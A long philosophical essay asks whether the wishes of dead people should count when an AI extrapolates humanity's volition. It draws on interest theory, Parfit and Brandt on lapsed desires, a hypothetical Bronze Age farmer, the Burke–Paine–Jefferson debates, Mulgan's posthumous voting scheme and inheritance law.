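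Whether the dead can have rights depends partly on what a right is. According to the will theory, having a right means having some control over another person's duty, such as the power to waive it or demand that they carry it out. Neither the dead nor infants have such control, so under this theory they have no rights. The interest theory ties a person's rights to duties that protect their interests. Matthew Kramer, who defends it, thinks that the dead can have rights for as long as they figure in the lives of the living. Bowen objects that Shakespeare would then keep his rights far longer than an ordinary philosopher, and that a woman who died without friends or family would have none. A notorious tyrant might keep his rights longer than any of them.

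Bowen bases the rights of the dead on their own interests instead. If things that people never experience can be good or bad for them, and it doesn't matter whether those things happen just before or just after death, then the dead can have rights for the same reasons as the living. Bowen used to argue the opposite. The argument won't persuade hedonists, who think only experiences can be good or bad for someone, and it doesn't settle which rights the dead have. But it would matter for people whom a conqueror wiped out, because their rights wouldn't depend on anyone remembering them.

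Stemplowska, in *Duties to the Dead*, reaches duties to past victims of injustice without relying on posthumous harm. Suppose a thief steals a novelist's manuscript from the publisher. Returning it removes an obstacle to the novelist's project while she is alive, and it removes the same obstacle after she has died. Stemplowska's argument has three steps:

1. Justice is concerned with people's opportunities to have their preferences fulfilled.
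2. People have preferences about what happens after their death, and the living can still fulfil them.
3. Nothing about these "surviving preferences" disqualifies them, so fulfilling them can make up for some of the injustice that the person suffered.

If someone murders an activist who was about to give money to a forest fund, a donation by others can restore a small part of what the murderer took. For Stemplowska, a dead person's preference counts only if it was their own and not a mere product of injustice, and if fulfilling it is compatible with other demands of justice, so nobody owes a dead racist a racist statue. The living will usually come first, because people can do far more for them. But if a living victim and a dead one both need their reputations repaired, and the living one will never feel any effect of the repair, Stemplowska sees no reason to favour the living one.

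The first step is the easiest to resist. Ronald Dworkin thought that a government should make people equal in their personal circumstances, but not in how far the world matches each person's vision of it. Stemplowska replies that a policy preventing people from realising any of their deeply held wishes for the world would seem unjust, even if it harmed nobody. It does seem unjust, but perhaps because it would stop people from pursuing what they cared about. The dead can no longer pursue anything, so other people have to bring about the result for them, which is a larger demand than not interfering. That demand is easiest to justify when injustice took away the person's own chance to bring about the result, as in Stemplowska's main cases.

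### Protection and a vote

If these arguments succeed, Tomas has a complaint about his manuscript, and might have similar ones about his grave or his good name. Suppose he also hoped that humanity would leave the stars wild. On an unrestricted desire theory, he has an interest in that too. If only desires about one's own life count, he has no such interest, because the fate of distant stars isn't part of his life. Scarre would recognize an interest if someone had made such a cause the purpose of her life, and gives the example of a woman devoted to saving Venice. But few of the dead can have devoted their lives to keeping the stars wild, and most never had a view on the matter.

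Having an interest in an outcome doesn't usually give someone a say in it. A shopkeeper in Lisbon may have a lot at stake in whether the United States starts a war, but she can't vote in American elections. On the interest theory, the dead can have rights because rights don't require control, so the theory can't show by itself that the dead should have control. Stemplowska is generous about the preferences of the dead, but says that their political projects must leave room for the democratic decisions of the living.

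The bargain between Ana and Ben shows the difference. Suppose two dead people shared Ana's values and also wanted their graves left undisturbed. A designer can protect the graves by ruling out every agreement that would disturb them. Ana and Ben have no use for the graves, so they make the same trade as before and get 0.7 each. If each dead person instead had the same weight as Ana or Ben, Ana's side would hold 75% of the total. Ben would lose as much as he did when Ana held that share alone, even though nobody had shown that he owed the dead anything.

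This doesn't settle the question. If a designer gives an infant weight simply because the outcome matters to her, and it can matter to Tomas too, the designer would need a reason to give him none. One possible reason is that he has less at stake. The infant has her whole life to live in the future that the AI shapes, while Tomas has a manuscript, a grave and some hopes. That might justify giving him less weight than her, but it's harder to see how it would justify giving him none.

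Protection also can't cover everything the dead wanted. It is in one way stronger than a vote, because the majority can't override it. It works for graves and manuscripts because people can usually leave one grave alone without disturbing another. But if Tomas wanted the stars left wild and another dead person wanted them settled, nobody could protect both wishes. Having an interest isn't enough to justify giving either of them influence over the stars, which would take an argument about who should decide.

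## Which wishes of past people would survive fuller knowledge and reflection?

Even if Tomas deserved some influence over the stars, an AI would have to work out which of his wishes to act on. He had given up most of them long before the crash. He also died with some false beliefs, which extrapolation would correct. The correction might change little for Tomas, who believed roughly what people alive today believe, but it could change almost everything for someone who died in the Bronze Age.

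### Wishes that nobody holds any more

People seldom feel bound by wishes they no longer have. Heathwood quotes an example from the philosopher Richard Brandt, who imagined that his six-year-old son wanted to ride a roller coaster on the boy's fiftieth birthday. Nobody planning the boy's life would set money aside for the ride, and if he doesn't want it at fifty, he seems to lose nothing by missing it. Brandt wasn't writing about the dead, but his example is a problem for the case for counting them, because a dead person no longer wants anything.

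R. M. Hare, a utilitarian philosopher, distinguished three kinds of preference: what people want now for now, what they will want later for then, and what they want now for later. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, quotes Hare's requirement that people should want above all to satisfy preferences of the first two kinds. A wish about what happens after one's death is of the third kind, so the requirement gives it no weight. Hajdin says the requirement can easily look ad hoc.

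Many wishes have an unspoken condition, which Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described as being conditional on their own persistence. You may want to swim when the moon rises tonight, but only if you still feel like it then. If you have lost interest by moonrise, nobody lets you down by stopping you from swimming. Brandt's son probably had a wish like this. Wishes about what happens after death are different, because someone who expects death to be the end has them despite knowing that they won't last until the event.

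That argument doesn't cover people who expected an afterlife, as many did in the past. Suppose a woman wanted her children to leave bread on her grave because she thought she would be hungry in the underworld. She may have wanted it only for as long as she was hungry there. If so, and if there is no underworld, her wish lapsed when she died, unlike Tomas's wish for his dictionary.

Unconditional wishes also raise a problem. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted more than anything to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, though he never decided that poetry mattered less. He thought most people would find it hard to believe that his old wish still gave him a strong reason to write poems.

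Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, describes a man who has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister used to be strongly against selling but now has some interest in it. If preferences count only by their strength, he should keep the house because of a wish she has given up. The same rule could favour an empty world over one with contented people in it, if the empty one fulfilled strong enough wishes of the dead.

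A hedonist can ignore past preferences, but must then also ignore a living father's wish for his daughters to be happy, unless the father learns that they are. Giving past preferences some weight, but less than present ones, would avoid both extremes, but Rønnow-Rasmussen finds no principled way to justify the difference. Krister Bykvist is more hopeful. He thinks a theory based on preferences can deal with those people have replaced, without dismissing any preference just because it is in the past.

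### Dying and changing one's mind

*Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* (Asker, 2024) holds that a wish stops counting once the person abandons it, as the sister did with her wish about the house but Tomas never did with his about the dictionary. A young Buddhist may want to remain one in old age, even if by then she no longer wants to be. If she converts to Christianity, she has abandoned that wish, and going against it no longer harms her. In an example from David Boonin, Alice wants her husband to scatter her ashes on her favourite mountain, but after her death he flushes them down the toilet. Alice never abandoned her wish, so it can still count.

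Boonin, by contrast, holds that living as a Christian in old age makes the convert's life as a whole go worse in one respect, because it frustrates what she wanted when she was young. He accepts that it also makes the rest of her life go better. Asker replies that some people will doubt that it harms her at all.

Heathwood has a counterexample to the rule about changing one's mind. Suppose Brandt's son lost his wish to ride a roller coaster because he hit his head. He never changed his mind, but it still seems that we can ignore the wish on his birthday. Asker would treat the head injury like death, as an involuntary loss of the wish, so Asker and Heathwood disagree about whether the old wish could still matter.

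But at fifty the son has other wishes, and the ride might spoil his day. The example may show only that what he wants now comes first. The dead have no present wishes that could take priority over their old ones. *Remaining True to Ourselves* discusses a similar view about patients with severe mental impairments. On that view, it would be wrong to appeal to what a patient used to value while she can still value things, but once she can't, her former values can matter. The dead can no longer value anything, so the same reasoning would let their former values matter too.

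In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper considers an argument that starts from Parfit's claim that living people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about. The argument concludes that it doesn't matter what happens to the desires of the dead. Luper finds it subtly equivocal. One ambiguity is easy to see, since "no longer cares" can describe a person who has lost interest or a person who has died.

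Another possible explanation of why people ignore their old wishes is that frustrating such a wish is a real harm, but one they can reasonably disregard because it falls in the past. Heathwood describes a patient who can't remember whether he had a ten-hour painful operation yesterday or will have a one-hour one tomorrow. He should hope for the first, though it is much worse, because it would be over. If this explanation is right, the dead could suffer harms that give nobody a reason to act. But it is debatable whether other people should share the patient's preference, and only other people can carry out a dead person's wishes.

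Some people think the only reasons to honour such wishes are practical. A commenter on *What We Owe the Past*, an online essay, suggests that societies probably work better when their members can expect others to make some effort for them after they die. This supports carrying out the will of someone who died last year, but it gives much less reason to honour the wishes of a villager who died thousands of years ago.

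Parfit (1995) said in an interview that most good reasons for acting come from our reasons for having our desires, not from the desires themselves. On that view, the archive director should publish the dictionary mainly because a dying language is worth recording, which was also why Tomas wanted it published. A wish he held for bad reasons would give her much less reason to carry it out.

### One farmer's wishes

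Imagine a farmer who died in about 1500 BC, in a village beside a river. Here are some of the things he wanted:

| Wish | His reason |
|---|---|
| A good barley harvest next year | His family had to eat |
| The village across the river burnt down | Its witches sent the fever that killed his son |
| Grain poured on his grave every spring | The dead get hungry |
| The storm god's shrine kept standing for ever | The god holds back the floods, and the farmer's father built the shrine |
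| His descendants to keep his fields | They are his family |
| His people's songs still sung | He loves them |

Past people's wishes for a good harvest can be excluded first, because nobody can now change how those harvests turned out. As Rønnow-Rasmussen points out, most past preferences were about times that have also passed.

Some wishes depend on false beliefs. In an online argument about whether utilitarians should count the dead, one commenter compared a man who wants burial at sea because he loves the sea with a man who wants it because he thinks the god Poseidon will then resurrect him. The commenter would honour the first wish and disregard the second. The second man wants to live again, and burial at sea won't achieve that. The farmer's wish to burn the other village fails in the same way. He wanted the fever to stop killing children, but there were no witches causing it.

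The farmer's wish for grain is harder to judge. Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer Fred hopes to become a "celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody. When Fred learns that such beings are a myth, he still wants to be free of hatred, and he wants it more over the years. The farmer might likewise learn that the dead don't eat and still want his grandchildren to visit his grave every spring. Many people who expect no afterlife hope that someone will bring flowers to their graves.

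The shrine is the hardest case because the farmer has two reasons for wanting it and never had to choose between them. If he learned that floods come from snowmelt, he might want the shrine kept for his father's sake, or he might feel that his father had wasted his life on it. An AI might find both reactions about equally likely. Some believers would object to the procedure because it assumes that their god doesn't exist. But the AI would correct living believers in the same way, and if the storm god does exist, most living people would need correcting instead.

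His remaining wishes are mainly about his family, his people and perhaps his faith, and knowledge would change some of these too. After 3,500 years, the farmer probably has either no living descendants or many millions of them. If he has millions, some are surely also descended from people in the village across the river. His wish for his family to keep his fields might become goodwill towards half a continent, or it might cover only the grandchildren he knew, who died long ago. His people's songs are lost, but if he came to want every people to keep its songs, that wish would also apply to speakers of languages that are dying now, including the one in Tomas's dictionary.

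He might also decide that the living should settle these things for themselves, because they know far more about their world than he did and have to live in it. Yudkowsky takes a similar attitude to the people who will come after him. He thinks some key decisions rightly belong to people alive today but are "not beyond the rethinking of future generations". Counting the dead might make little difference if most of them would hand their influence to the living.

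Whether past people would defer to the living would depend on which of the living they trusted. A farmer from the past might defer only to his own descendants, or only to people who keep a shrine. Others would refuse to defer at all. *What We Owe the Past* imagines a conservationist who leaves a trust fund to save the rainforests. A later generation cares only about cuteness and spends the fund on wiping out 99.99% of the world's species. The essay accepts that people have made real moral progress but still asks how she would feel. She would surely want to know what her heirs valued before she left the decision to them. The living gain if the dead defer to them, so they have a motive to assume too quickly that the dead would. An AI could check by extrapolating the farmer's wishes, but if its extrapolation base included only the living, it would do so only if they asked.

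### Growing up with whom?

Extrapolated volition also has a social side. Yudkowsky wanted to know what people would wish if they "had grown up farther together". He didn't want the AI to extrapolate the person you would become alone in a padded cell, partly because people change one another and partly because company can make them nicer. People alive today would grow up with each other, but he didn't say who someone from the distant past would grow up with. There are at least three possibilities.

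The farmer could grow up further with his own village, with everyone in it learning what he learned. The result would be recognisably his, but the villagers might go on confirming each other's prejudices for a long time. He could instead grow up with the people alive today. After enough years he might think much as we do because we were around him, and counting him would then be little more than counting ourselves again. Or he could grow up with everyone who has ever lived. Since the dead outnumber the living, Ana and Ben might then come to think more like farmers. A designer who chose one of these options would be deciding much of the result before the bargaining began.

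Ideal-adviser theories, which say that what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would want for you, face a similar problem. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single adviser could know what every possible life is like. The experience of an Amish person who has never learned what the rest of society offers depends partly on not knowing it, and an adviser who remembers city life can't fully recover that experience. The farmer's adviser might likewise undervalue village life because it could no longer experience the village as the whole world.

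Connie Rosati raised a related worry in 1995. How a fact strikes people depends on their temperament and what they already care about, so someone who could take in every fact about every life might have to be so different from you that you would have no reason to accept their verdict as your own. The worry applies to everyone, but the farmer would have to change more than most people alive today.

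Sobel also objects that the adviser might find the actual person's life so poor compared with its own that it would recommend death. In response, a reader's comment under Arbital's entry suggests giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the person could have gained with enough time and resources. This might work for a young woman today who could spend forty years in libraries. The farmer had no libraries and couldn't read, so somebody would have to decide how much time and which resources to imagine for him. The more they imagined, the more Rosati's worry would apply.

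One answer is to extrapolate the farmer's wishes step by step, which Yudkowsky compares to having to climb a mountain from the foothills of the current self. The farmer as he was would guide the first step, and the slightly wiser farmer would guide the next. This gives him more influence over the result, but the order of the steps could still matter. He might distrust everything foreigners later told him about right and wrong if he first learned how foreign armies had conquered his valley, but he might listen if he first learned how foreign medicine could have saved his son.

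Unlike the farmer, living people can object to how their wishes are interpreted. Yudkowsky thinks that in ordinary life, you shouldn't claim to act on a friend's volition once the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. He didn't apply this rule to a superintelligence, but a living person could at least complain that the AI had misread her, and others could look into it.

Yudkowsky tentatively proposed that as a wish gets further from a person's present views, a request to do something should lose weight much faster than a warning against doing it. Almost anything the farmer's volition implied about settling the stars or copying minds would be far from what he actually thought. Under this rule, the dead would have more power to prevent things than to bring them about. In the argument about burial at sea, another commenter worried that the preferences of the dead would be a permanent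 conservative force, since only living people can change their minds. Extrapolation partly answers this worry because it takes into account how the dead would have changed their minds, but favoring their warnings over their requests brings some of it back.

### Would the ancient Greeks come round?

Arbital discusses what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had been the first to build a superintelligence. The entry supposes that if they had given it their own values, they would have told it to aim for glorious deaths in battle. They could have done better by telling it to follow their extrapolated volitions, but if they had reviewed the result before approving it, the lack of glorious deaths might have horrified them.

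According to the entry, Greeks who had learned and reflected would want something very different from what actual Greeks wanted. Yudkowsky's Americans of 1800, who recoil at America in 2000, might change in the same way. Knowledge would remove the false beliefs about race behind some of their horror. But some of it also came from the profits and status that slavery gave them, and knowledge alone wouldn't remove those motives, though a wish to be better people might.

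By now, everyone whose wishes the Greeks' AI extrapolated would be dead. Anyone who thinks the Greeks' plan would have turned out well is therefore trusting dead people's extrapolated wishes with the entire future, and can hardly object that giving those people a share of it is too dangerous. If someone thinks the plan would have turned out badly, they have a reason to worry about using it now. A defender of the living-only base could reply that people have since crossed some threshold, perhaps with modern science or mass literacy, and that extrapolation is safe only for people who have crossed it. That may be true, but neither Yudkowsky nor Arbital argues for it.

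We have reason to expect many old disagreements to fade. Yudkowsky points out that people often disagree because they guess differently about the facts, reason poorly, or act on impulses they would rather not have. He also thinks that hatreds tend to cancel out when people's wishes are combined, while love adds up. The farmer wanted the village across the river destroyed, and its people may have wanted the same for his, but both villages wanted their children to live.

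Over the past few centuries, many societies have turned against slavery, torture, wars of conquest and the subjection of women. The philosopher Michael Huemer argued in 2016 that the best explanation for so many societies moving in the same direction is that people have been getting closer to the moral truth. If he is right, the dead died at an earlier stage of this progress, and more knowledge should bring them to the moral views we are moving toward.

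Other explanations are possible. Richer societies may find it easier to be tolerant, and powerful countries spread their values through trade, schools and conquest. The societies that changed influenced each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had changed independently. Even if people really have made progress on slavery and torture, they might never agree about what children owe their parents.

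Sharon Street denies that reflection must lead everyone to the same values. In a 2009 paper, she discusses Allan Gibbard's imaginary Caligula, whose highest aim is to make other people suffer. He has all the facts, makes no mistakes in reasoning and holds no values that conflict with this aim. Street accepts that he would have reason to torture people, because on her view a person's reasons depend on the values they start with. Further argument wouldn't change his aim, since he has no conflicting value for it to appeal to.

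Caligula shows that such a mind is possible, not that any real person has one. The Greeks whom Arbital imagines certainly weren't so consistent. In the *Iliad*, Achilles chooses glory and an early death over a long life at home. In the *Odyssey*, his ghost says he would rather be a poor man's hired labourer than king of all the dead. Greeks who heard both poems already knew one argument against a glorious death. But a Greek could know both poems by heart, learn everything we know about war, and still admire a short, brave life more than we do, and it is hard to say what mistake he would be making.

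Yudkowsky thinks it quite unlikely that there is a single moral theory for everyone to discover, and Arbital's entry expresses doubt that all human beings start from the same implicit moral questions. Partial agreement seems the most likely outcome. Wishes that depend on belief in witches or racial myths should mostly disappear, but differences over honour, family, purity and independence could last much longer.

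### How much difference it would make

A small model shows why this matters. Suppose that people's views on some question lie on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that duty to one's family should always come first and 1 means that personal freedom should. Let $L$ be the average view of the living before any reflection, $D$ the average view of the dead, and $r$ the fraction of the gap between them that remains after everyone has learned and reflected. If the dead have a share $s$ of the total weight and the AI adopts the weighted average, counting them moves the result by

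$$s \times r \times (D-L)$$

Suppose $L$ is 0.8, $D$ is 0.2 and the dead have half the weight. If reflection closes the whole gap, counting the dead changes nothing. If a tenth of the gap remains, counting them moves the result 0.03 towards family duty. If half remains, the result moves 0.15, and if all of it remains, 0.3. A Nash bargain doesn't take averages, but it also gives the same result with or without the dead when everyone wants exactly the same outcome.

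The farmer could share every living person's ethics and still care more than anyone else about his own grave. Counting him would make no difference only if the living, having reached the same conclusions, already gave his grave all the protection he would ask for.

The model also assumes that the dead don't affect the views the living would reach. If everyone developed their views together, adding billions of farmers to the group could change the view they all came to share. Counting the dead might then change the outcome a great deal, even though everyone agreed on it in the end.

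So counting the dead matters most on questions where people's views after reflection still depend on the culture they started in. An AI could probably leave the dead out when deciding whether to prevent famines, because nearly everyone who ever lived would want them prevented. But counting the dead could change the answer to whether people should be free to leave their families or copy their minds. For such questions, the AI would also need to know fairly exactly what the farmer's culture was like, because a mistake about it would carry through to the result.

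If a difference between the wishes of the dead and the living survives fuller knowledge and reflection, the living can't attribute it to the ignorance of the dead. Parfit asked why he should assume that his present ideals were more likely to be right than those he held when he was younger. People's judgement doesn't always improve, and he observed that many poets make worse and worse selections from their own work in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*. This doubt supports giving equal weight to the ideals of everyone who seems as likely to be right as oneself, and it doesn't exclude the dead. But Parfit was also drawn to the opposite view, because it may be absurd to tell people that they must not value more what they value more.

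## Should the dead have a political voice?

Even if learning and reflection cured the farmer's ignorance, the living could object that the world is now theirs to run. Political writers debated that objection in the 1790s, when the French Revolution made people ask what authority old institutions had over those living under them.

### Burke's partnership and Paine's reply

In a London sermon in November 1789, the minister Richard Price claimed that the English had a right to choose their own governors and to remove them for misconduct. Edmund Burke, a member of Parliament, answered him in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). Burke agreed that society is a contract, but he argued that people couldn't dissolve it at will, as they could a partnership to trade in pepper and coffee. Its aims, he said, included science, art and virtue, which take many generations to achieve, so he called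 it a partnership between the living, the dead and people not yet born. He described the living as "life-renters" who had no right to destroy the whole fabric of their society, just as a tenant for life may use a house but mustn't pull it down.

Burke also relied on a promise Parliament had made a century earlier, when it submitted to King William and Queen Mary in the name of the people and all their descendants for ever. He argued that if the English had ever had a right to elect their kings, they gave it up then, for themselves and their descendants.

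Thomas Paine, in *Rights of Man* (1791), denied that a Parliament could bind later generations for ever. He accepted that the old Parliament could act for the people who had given it authority, but the unborn had not given it any. He argued that since even a parent loses control of a child at twenty-one, no Parliament could control everyone for ever. Paine called "governing beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies. People still obey laws whose makers died centuries ago, but Paine thought these laws get their force from the living, who could repeal them and haven't.

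Paine's explanation works only where the living can repeal what they inherit. If nobody can change a superintelligence's goals once it is running, the people living under those goals in a hundred years won't have consented to them in Paine's sense, even if everyone alive at the start agreed. So his argument counts against giving the farmer a share of power, but also against letting Ana and Ben settle the fate of the stars for good, because they too would be governing after their deaths.

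### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, had raised the same question in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He believed that nobody on either side of the Atlantic had yet asked whether one generation may bind another. He answered that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living and that the dead have no powers or rights over it. A usufruct is a right to use someone else's property without damaging it. Dees (2023), in *A Partnership for the Ages*, points out that Jefferson's principle therefore gives each generation a duty to leave the world in as good a state as it found it.

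Jefferson used French mortality tables to work out how long a generation's decisions could last. He calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. After about nineteen years, the majority that had agreed to a law would no longer exist, so he concluded that every law and constitution should expire by then, and that no generation should take on debts it couldn't repay in that time. In 1824, he still held that a generation may bind itself only while its majority is alive, as he wrote to the English reformer John Cartwright. He added that the dead "are not even things", because the matter that made up their bodies is now part of other animals, plants and minerals.

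Because people live longer now, Jefferson's calculation would give roughly forty years today. His rule would exclude the farmer, but under it a settlement that counted only the living would also lapse after that time, when most of those people had died. The AI would then have to extrapolate a new set of people. If it had found a way to stop ageing by then, most of the first set might never die, and Jefferson's rule would let their decisions stand.

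Madison replied that the living can claim the earth only in its natural state, and nobody inherits it in that state. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes his view that the improvements made by the dead place an obligation on the living who benefit from them. He thought the living could meet it only by carrying out the wishes that came with the improvements. For example, he argued that a generation that borrows to fight a war of independence does so largely for its descendants, who can fairly be asked to keep paying for more than nineteen years. Madison also worried that property and contracts would become insecure whenever the laws behind them were about to expire. Coursera's course on the letter reports that most commentators have agreed with him that Jefferson's scheme was impractical.

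The debt Madison describes is much narrower than a share of power. Suppose an engineer gave a town a bridge on condition that nobody ever paid a toll to cross it. The town may owe it to her to keep the crossing free, but she gets no say in how the town runs its schools. The Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living* counts the American Constitution among the improvements for which Americans owe a debt to the dead. But the framers included a procedure for amending it, so later generations can respect the framers' wishes and still change it.

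### The democracy of the dead

The English writer G. K. Chesterton called tradition "the democracy of the dead" in *Orthodoxy* (1908), though the phrase is often credited to Burke. Chesterton wrote that tradition gives votes to our ancestors, the most obscure of all classes. He thought that democrats, who object to disqualifying people because of the accident of their birth, should also object to disqualifying them because of the accident of their death.

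The phrase would have been odd coming from Burke, who thought little of settling political questions by counting living people and is unlikely to have wanted to count the dead. In his *Reflections*, he called a perfect democracy "the most shameless thing in the world". When people argued that twenty-four million French citizens ought to prevail over two hundred thousand, he replied that this would be true if a constitution were a problem of arithmetic.

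Burke admired tradition mainly for the experience behind it. He thought each person's reason was limited, and that people would do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". Because governing takes more experience than anyone can gain in a lifetime, he thought people should be very cautious about pulling down an institution that has worked for centuries. On this reading, tradition is evidence about what works, since the dead tried various ways of living together and kept some of them.

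Chesterton's metaphor suggests a different reading, in which the dead are members of society with their own votes. He doesn't keep strictly to it, since he also says that tradition asks us not to neglect a good man's opinion merely because he is our father, and we can listen to a father's opinion without giving him a vote.

A small calculation shows how far apart evidence and votes can be. Suppose a custom is equally likely to be good or bad for people, and any generation that examines it judges correctly 60% of the time. If ten generations examine it independently and all approve, the odds that it is good are

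$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{10}\approx 58 \text{ to } 1$$

If only the first generation examined it and the other nine copied their parents, the odds are still just 1.5 to 1. But ten generations of equal size have ten times as many votes as one, whether or not they all examined it.

Evidence can also become redundant. Once an AI knows that floods come from snowmelt, the farmer's opinion about what causes them adds nothing, but his vote, if he had one, would count as much as before. A practice's long survival can also be poor evidence that it is good. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, partly because the people who knew best how bad it was had no power to end it.

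A superintelligence could use everything the past has to teach without counting the dead in the bargain. Under CEV, history would be part of what living people learned. The AI could show Ana how earlier peoples fared when they settled empty land, and whether they regretted it. It could even extrapolate the farmer, tell her what he had concluded about duty to one's parents, and let her decide whether she agreed. To give him a vote, the designers would have to give him a positive weight in the bargain, which would affect the result even if Ana heard his conclusions and disagreed.

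Counting the dead wouldn't necessarily favour tradition. Customs often survived because powerful people wanted them to. About half the dead were women, and many were slaves or serfs. If they had votes, they might reject customs that their masters and husbands handed down in everyone's name.

Chesterton's comparison between birth and death is less persuasive. A person born poor can learn about the issues and will live with the result of the election, so excluding her because of her birth is arbitrary. A dead person can't do either, which might be relevant to whether he should vote.

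### Ten votes for life

In *La démocratie post mortem* (2003), the philosopher Tim Mulgan describes how a state could enfranchise the dead in practice. Each adult would receive a fixed stock of ten votes. People could skip elections and leave their unused votes to a proxy when they died. They could also leave the proxy binding instructions, including how to find out what they wanted after death. A believer in spirits could, for example, tell her proxy to consult a medium before each election.

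Mulgan's argument for taking the idea seriously starts from liberal neutrality, the principle that the state shouldn't take sides on disputed religious or metaphysical questions. People disagree about what happens after death, and a state that lets only the living vote ignores the possibility that the dead have a legitimate interest in how it is run. The state can't claim that giving them votes is impossible, because his scheme shows how to do it. Liberals who prefer to let only the living vote therefore need to explain how that is neutral, which is a weaker conclusion than that the dead must have the vote.

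The fixed stock prevents the dead from taking over. In a country of 10 million adults, 200,000 people might come of age and 200,000 adults die each year. If everyone who died kept one vote in every later election, the dead would have as many votes as the living after 50 years, and nine-tenths of all votes after 450 years. Under Mulgan's scheme, the state would issue 2 million votes a year, and people couldn't keep casting more than that. If they died with two votes left on average, proxies would cast at most a fifth of the votes in the long run. Someone who died at 25 would leave more votes than someone who died at 90, which would partly make up for the elections she missed.

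A liberal could answer that neutrality would be too demanding if it required giving the dead votes. Some people believe that rivers or gods have interests, but few liberals think the state must give rivers or gods votes in case that belief is true. Mulgan could reply that the dead, unlike rivers, were once citizens, and that his scheme gives everyone the same number of votes. Someone who thinks death is the end can use all ten votes before dying and lose nothing.

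Neutrality about the afterlife makes more sense when designers choose the extrapolation base than when the AI does the extrapolating. Designers disagree about the afterlife as much as other citizens do, so they might also owe the dead an explanation for whom they count. But once the AI starts correcting people's beliefs, it has to adopt some view of what happens after death. If it found good evidence that nobody survives, it could no longer justify counting the dead on the ground that they might still exist and want things.

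The scheme would suit people like Ines, who die after everyone has agreed to a plan but before the AI runs, because they could name a proxy and write instructions while they were alive. The neutrality argument applies to the farmer as much as to Ines, since people also disagree about whether he still exists, but the scheme wouldn't work for him. He never had a stock of votes to save, he chose nobody to cast them, and any instructions he gave his sons are lost.

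Someone alive today would have to choose a proxy for the farmer, and would gain influence by choosing. ConservativeHome's *Heresy of the week* (2014) raised a similar problem with a proposal to represent future generations by giving campaign groups and charities 10% of all votes. The columnist thought our grandchildren wouldn't want us to run up huge public debts, but expected the left-leaning people who run such groups to vote for more borrowing. Dees notes that anyone appointed to enforce the partnership between generations would have a conflict of interest, because she would belong to one of them. An AI proxy would have no grandchildren to favour, but its designers would still decide how it should speak for the farmer.

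### What the law lets the dead control

Existing democracies don't let people vote after death, except by accident. British voters can post their ballots up to two weeks before polling day. *Vote of the Dead*, a news story archived by News Sniffer, reports a calculation by Kingsley Purdam, a lecturer at the University of Manchester, that nearly 25,500 people could die in that time and up to 3,000 dead people could take part in a general election. Some American states count the ballot of a person who votes early and then dies, while others discard it. But these voters were alive when they chose, and they could read about the candidates. They are more like Paulo, who died the day after the AI extrapolated his wishes, than like the farmer.

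Courts give the dead far more control over property. Lawyers call this the dead hand, or mortmain in old legal French. Burke used the word with approval when he wrote that the English held their liberties in "a kind of mortmain forever". Judges were more wary of it. English landowners could once use an entail, or fee tail, to fix who would inherit an estate for generations, and no heir could change it. *The Invisible Hand from the Grave* (Lam, 2019) describes how judges began to limit this power in the late seventeenth century. The rule they developed let the dead control property for roughly the lifetimes of people already alive plus twenty-one years, or about a century in practice. The American industrialist Wellington Burt withheld his fortune until twenty-one years after the death of the last grandchild born in his lifetime, and his descendants had to wait ninety-one years for it.

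Delaware abolished the limit in 1995 for everything except land, and other American states followed to attract rich people's money. A family can now set up a dynasty trust, which may pay descendants for ever on conditions its founder chose, such as not smoking or not converting to Catholicism.

Charitable trusts can last for ever too, but courts will change a purpose that has become illegal. Under the doctrine of cy-près, the money must then go to something close to what the donor wanted. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, left his fortune to a school for poor white orphan boys, and the school can no longer turn away children of other races. Cy-près loosely resembles extrapolation, since both try to work out what a dead person's purpose requires in a world they didn't foresee. But a court changes as little as it can, and it doesn't ask whether Hershey would have become less prejudiced if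 he had known more.

Laws that enforce wills give the dead a say over things they owned. No one has ever owned the stars, so these laws set no precedent for giving the dead a say in what happens to the stars.

### Lam's objections

Lam thinks the law treats the wishes of the dead inconsistently. He imagines a country where people can use their wills to cast a vote in every future election, which nearly everyone would reject. The founder of a business also can't require it to stay in her home town after her death. A shorter version of his argument on the Blog of the APA adds that the state won't stop a widow from remarrying, even if she promised her dying husband that she wouldn't. Yet trillions of dollars in the American economy are tied up in carrying out the wishes of the dead. Lam finds no relevant difference between property and votes, since people can give away either on conditions or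 promise it for later, as when voters in different states agree to swap votes. He concludes that both rights should end at death.

Someone who approves of wills could use the same comparison to argue that the dead should have votes too. Lam therefore needs reasons against perpetual votes that don't depend on current law, and he gives several. The dead are permanently underinformed, because they can't learn how technology, the climate or moral opinion has changed. They no longer gain or lose by what governments do. Their votes would also dilute the power of living people to shape the institutions that the living and their descendants have to live under.

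A defender of posthumous voting answers the first objection in Obiter Dicta's *The Voting Dead*. Societies once unjustly denied women, minorities and the poor the vote, partly because they had too little education. People who knew they would have a vote after death could also leave detailed directions. But unlike the poor, the dead can't be educated, and directions help only with questions the voter foresaw. A will written in 1900 might cover tariffs or the monarchy, but nobody then could have left instructions about copying minds into computers.

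Extrapolation answers the objection much better than directions do, if the AI knows enough about the person to carry it out. Lam describes a man who spends his life on a homeopathic cure for pneumonia, the disease that killed his mother. He dies wanting people to publish his book. They do, and hundreds of readers die because they trust it instead of seeking proper treatment. Lam argues that if it wrongs the dead to let their projects come to nothing, it wrongs them at least as much to carry out projects that do harm. The living have to judge which projects would do harm, so he thinks they may as well ask what is best for their own world.

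If the homeopath had learned that his cure didn't work, he would presumably have burnt the manuscript himself, since he wanted to save people like his mother. His case is a reason to follow his extrapolated wishes instead of his stated ones. It doesn't show, as Lam believes it does, that his wishes never matter. The AI would also have to keep updating the extrapolation. If it informed the homeopath once and then left his share unchanged for a thousand years, he would gradually become underinformed again.

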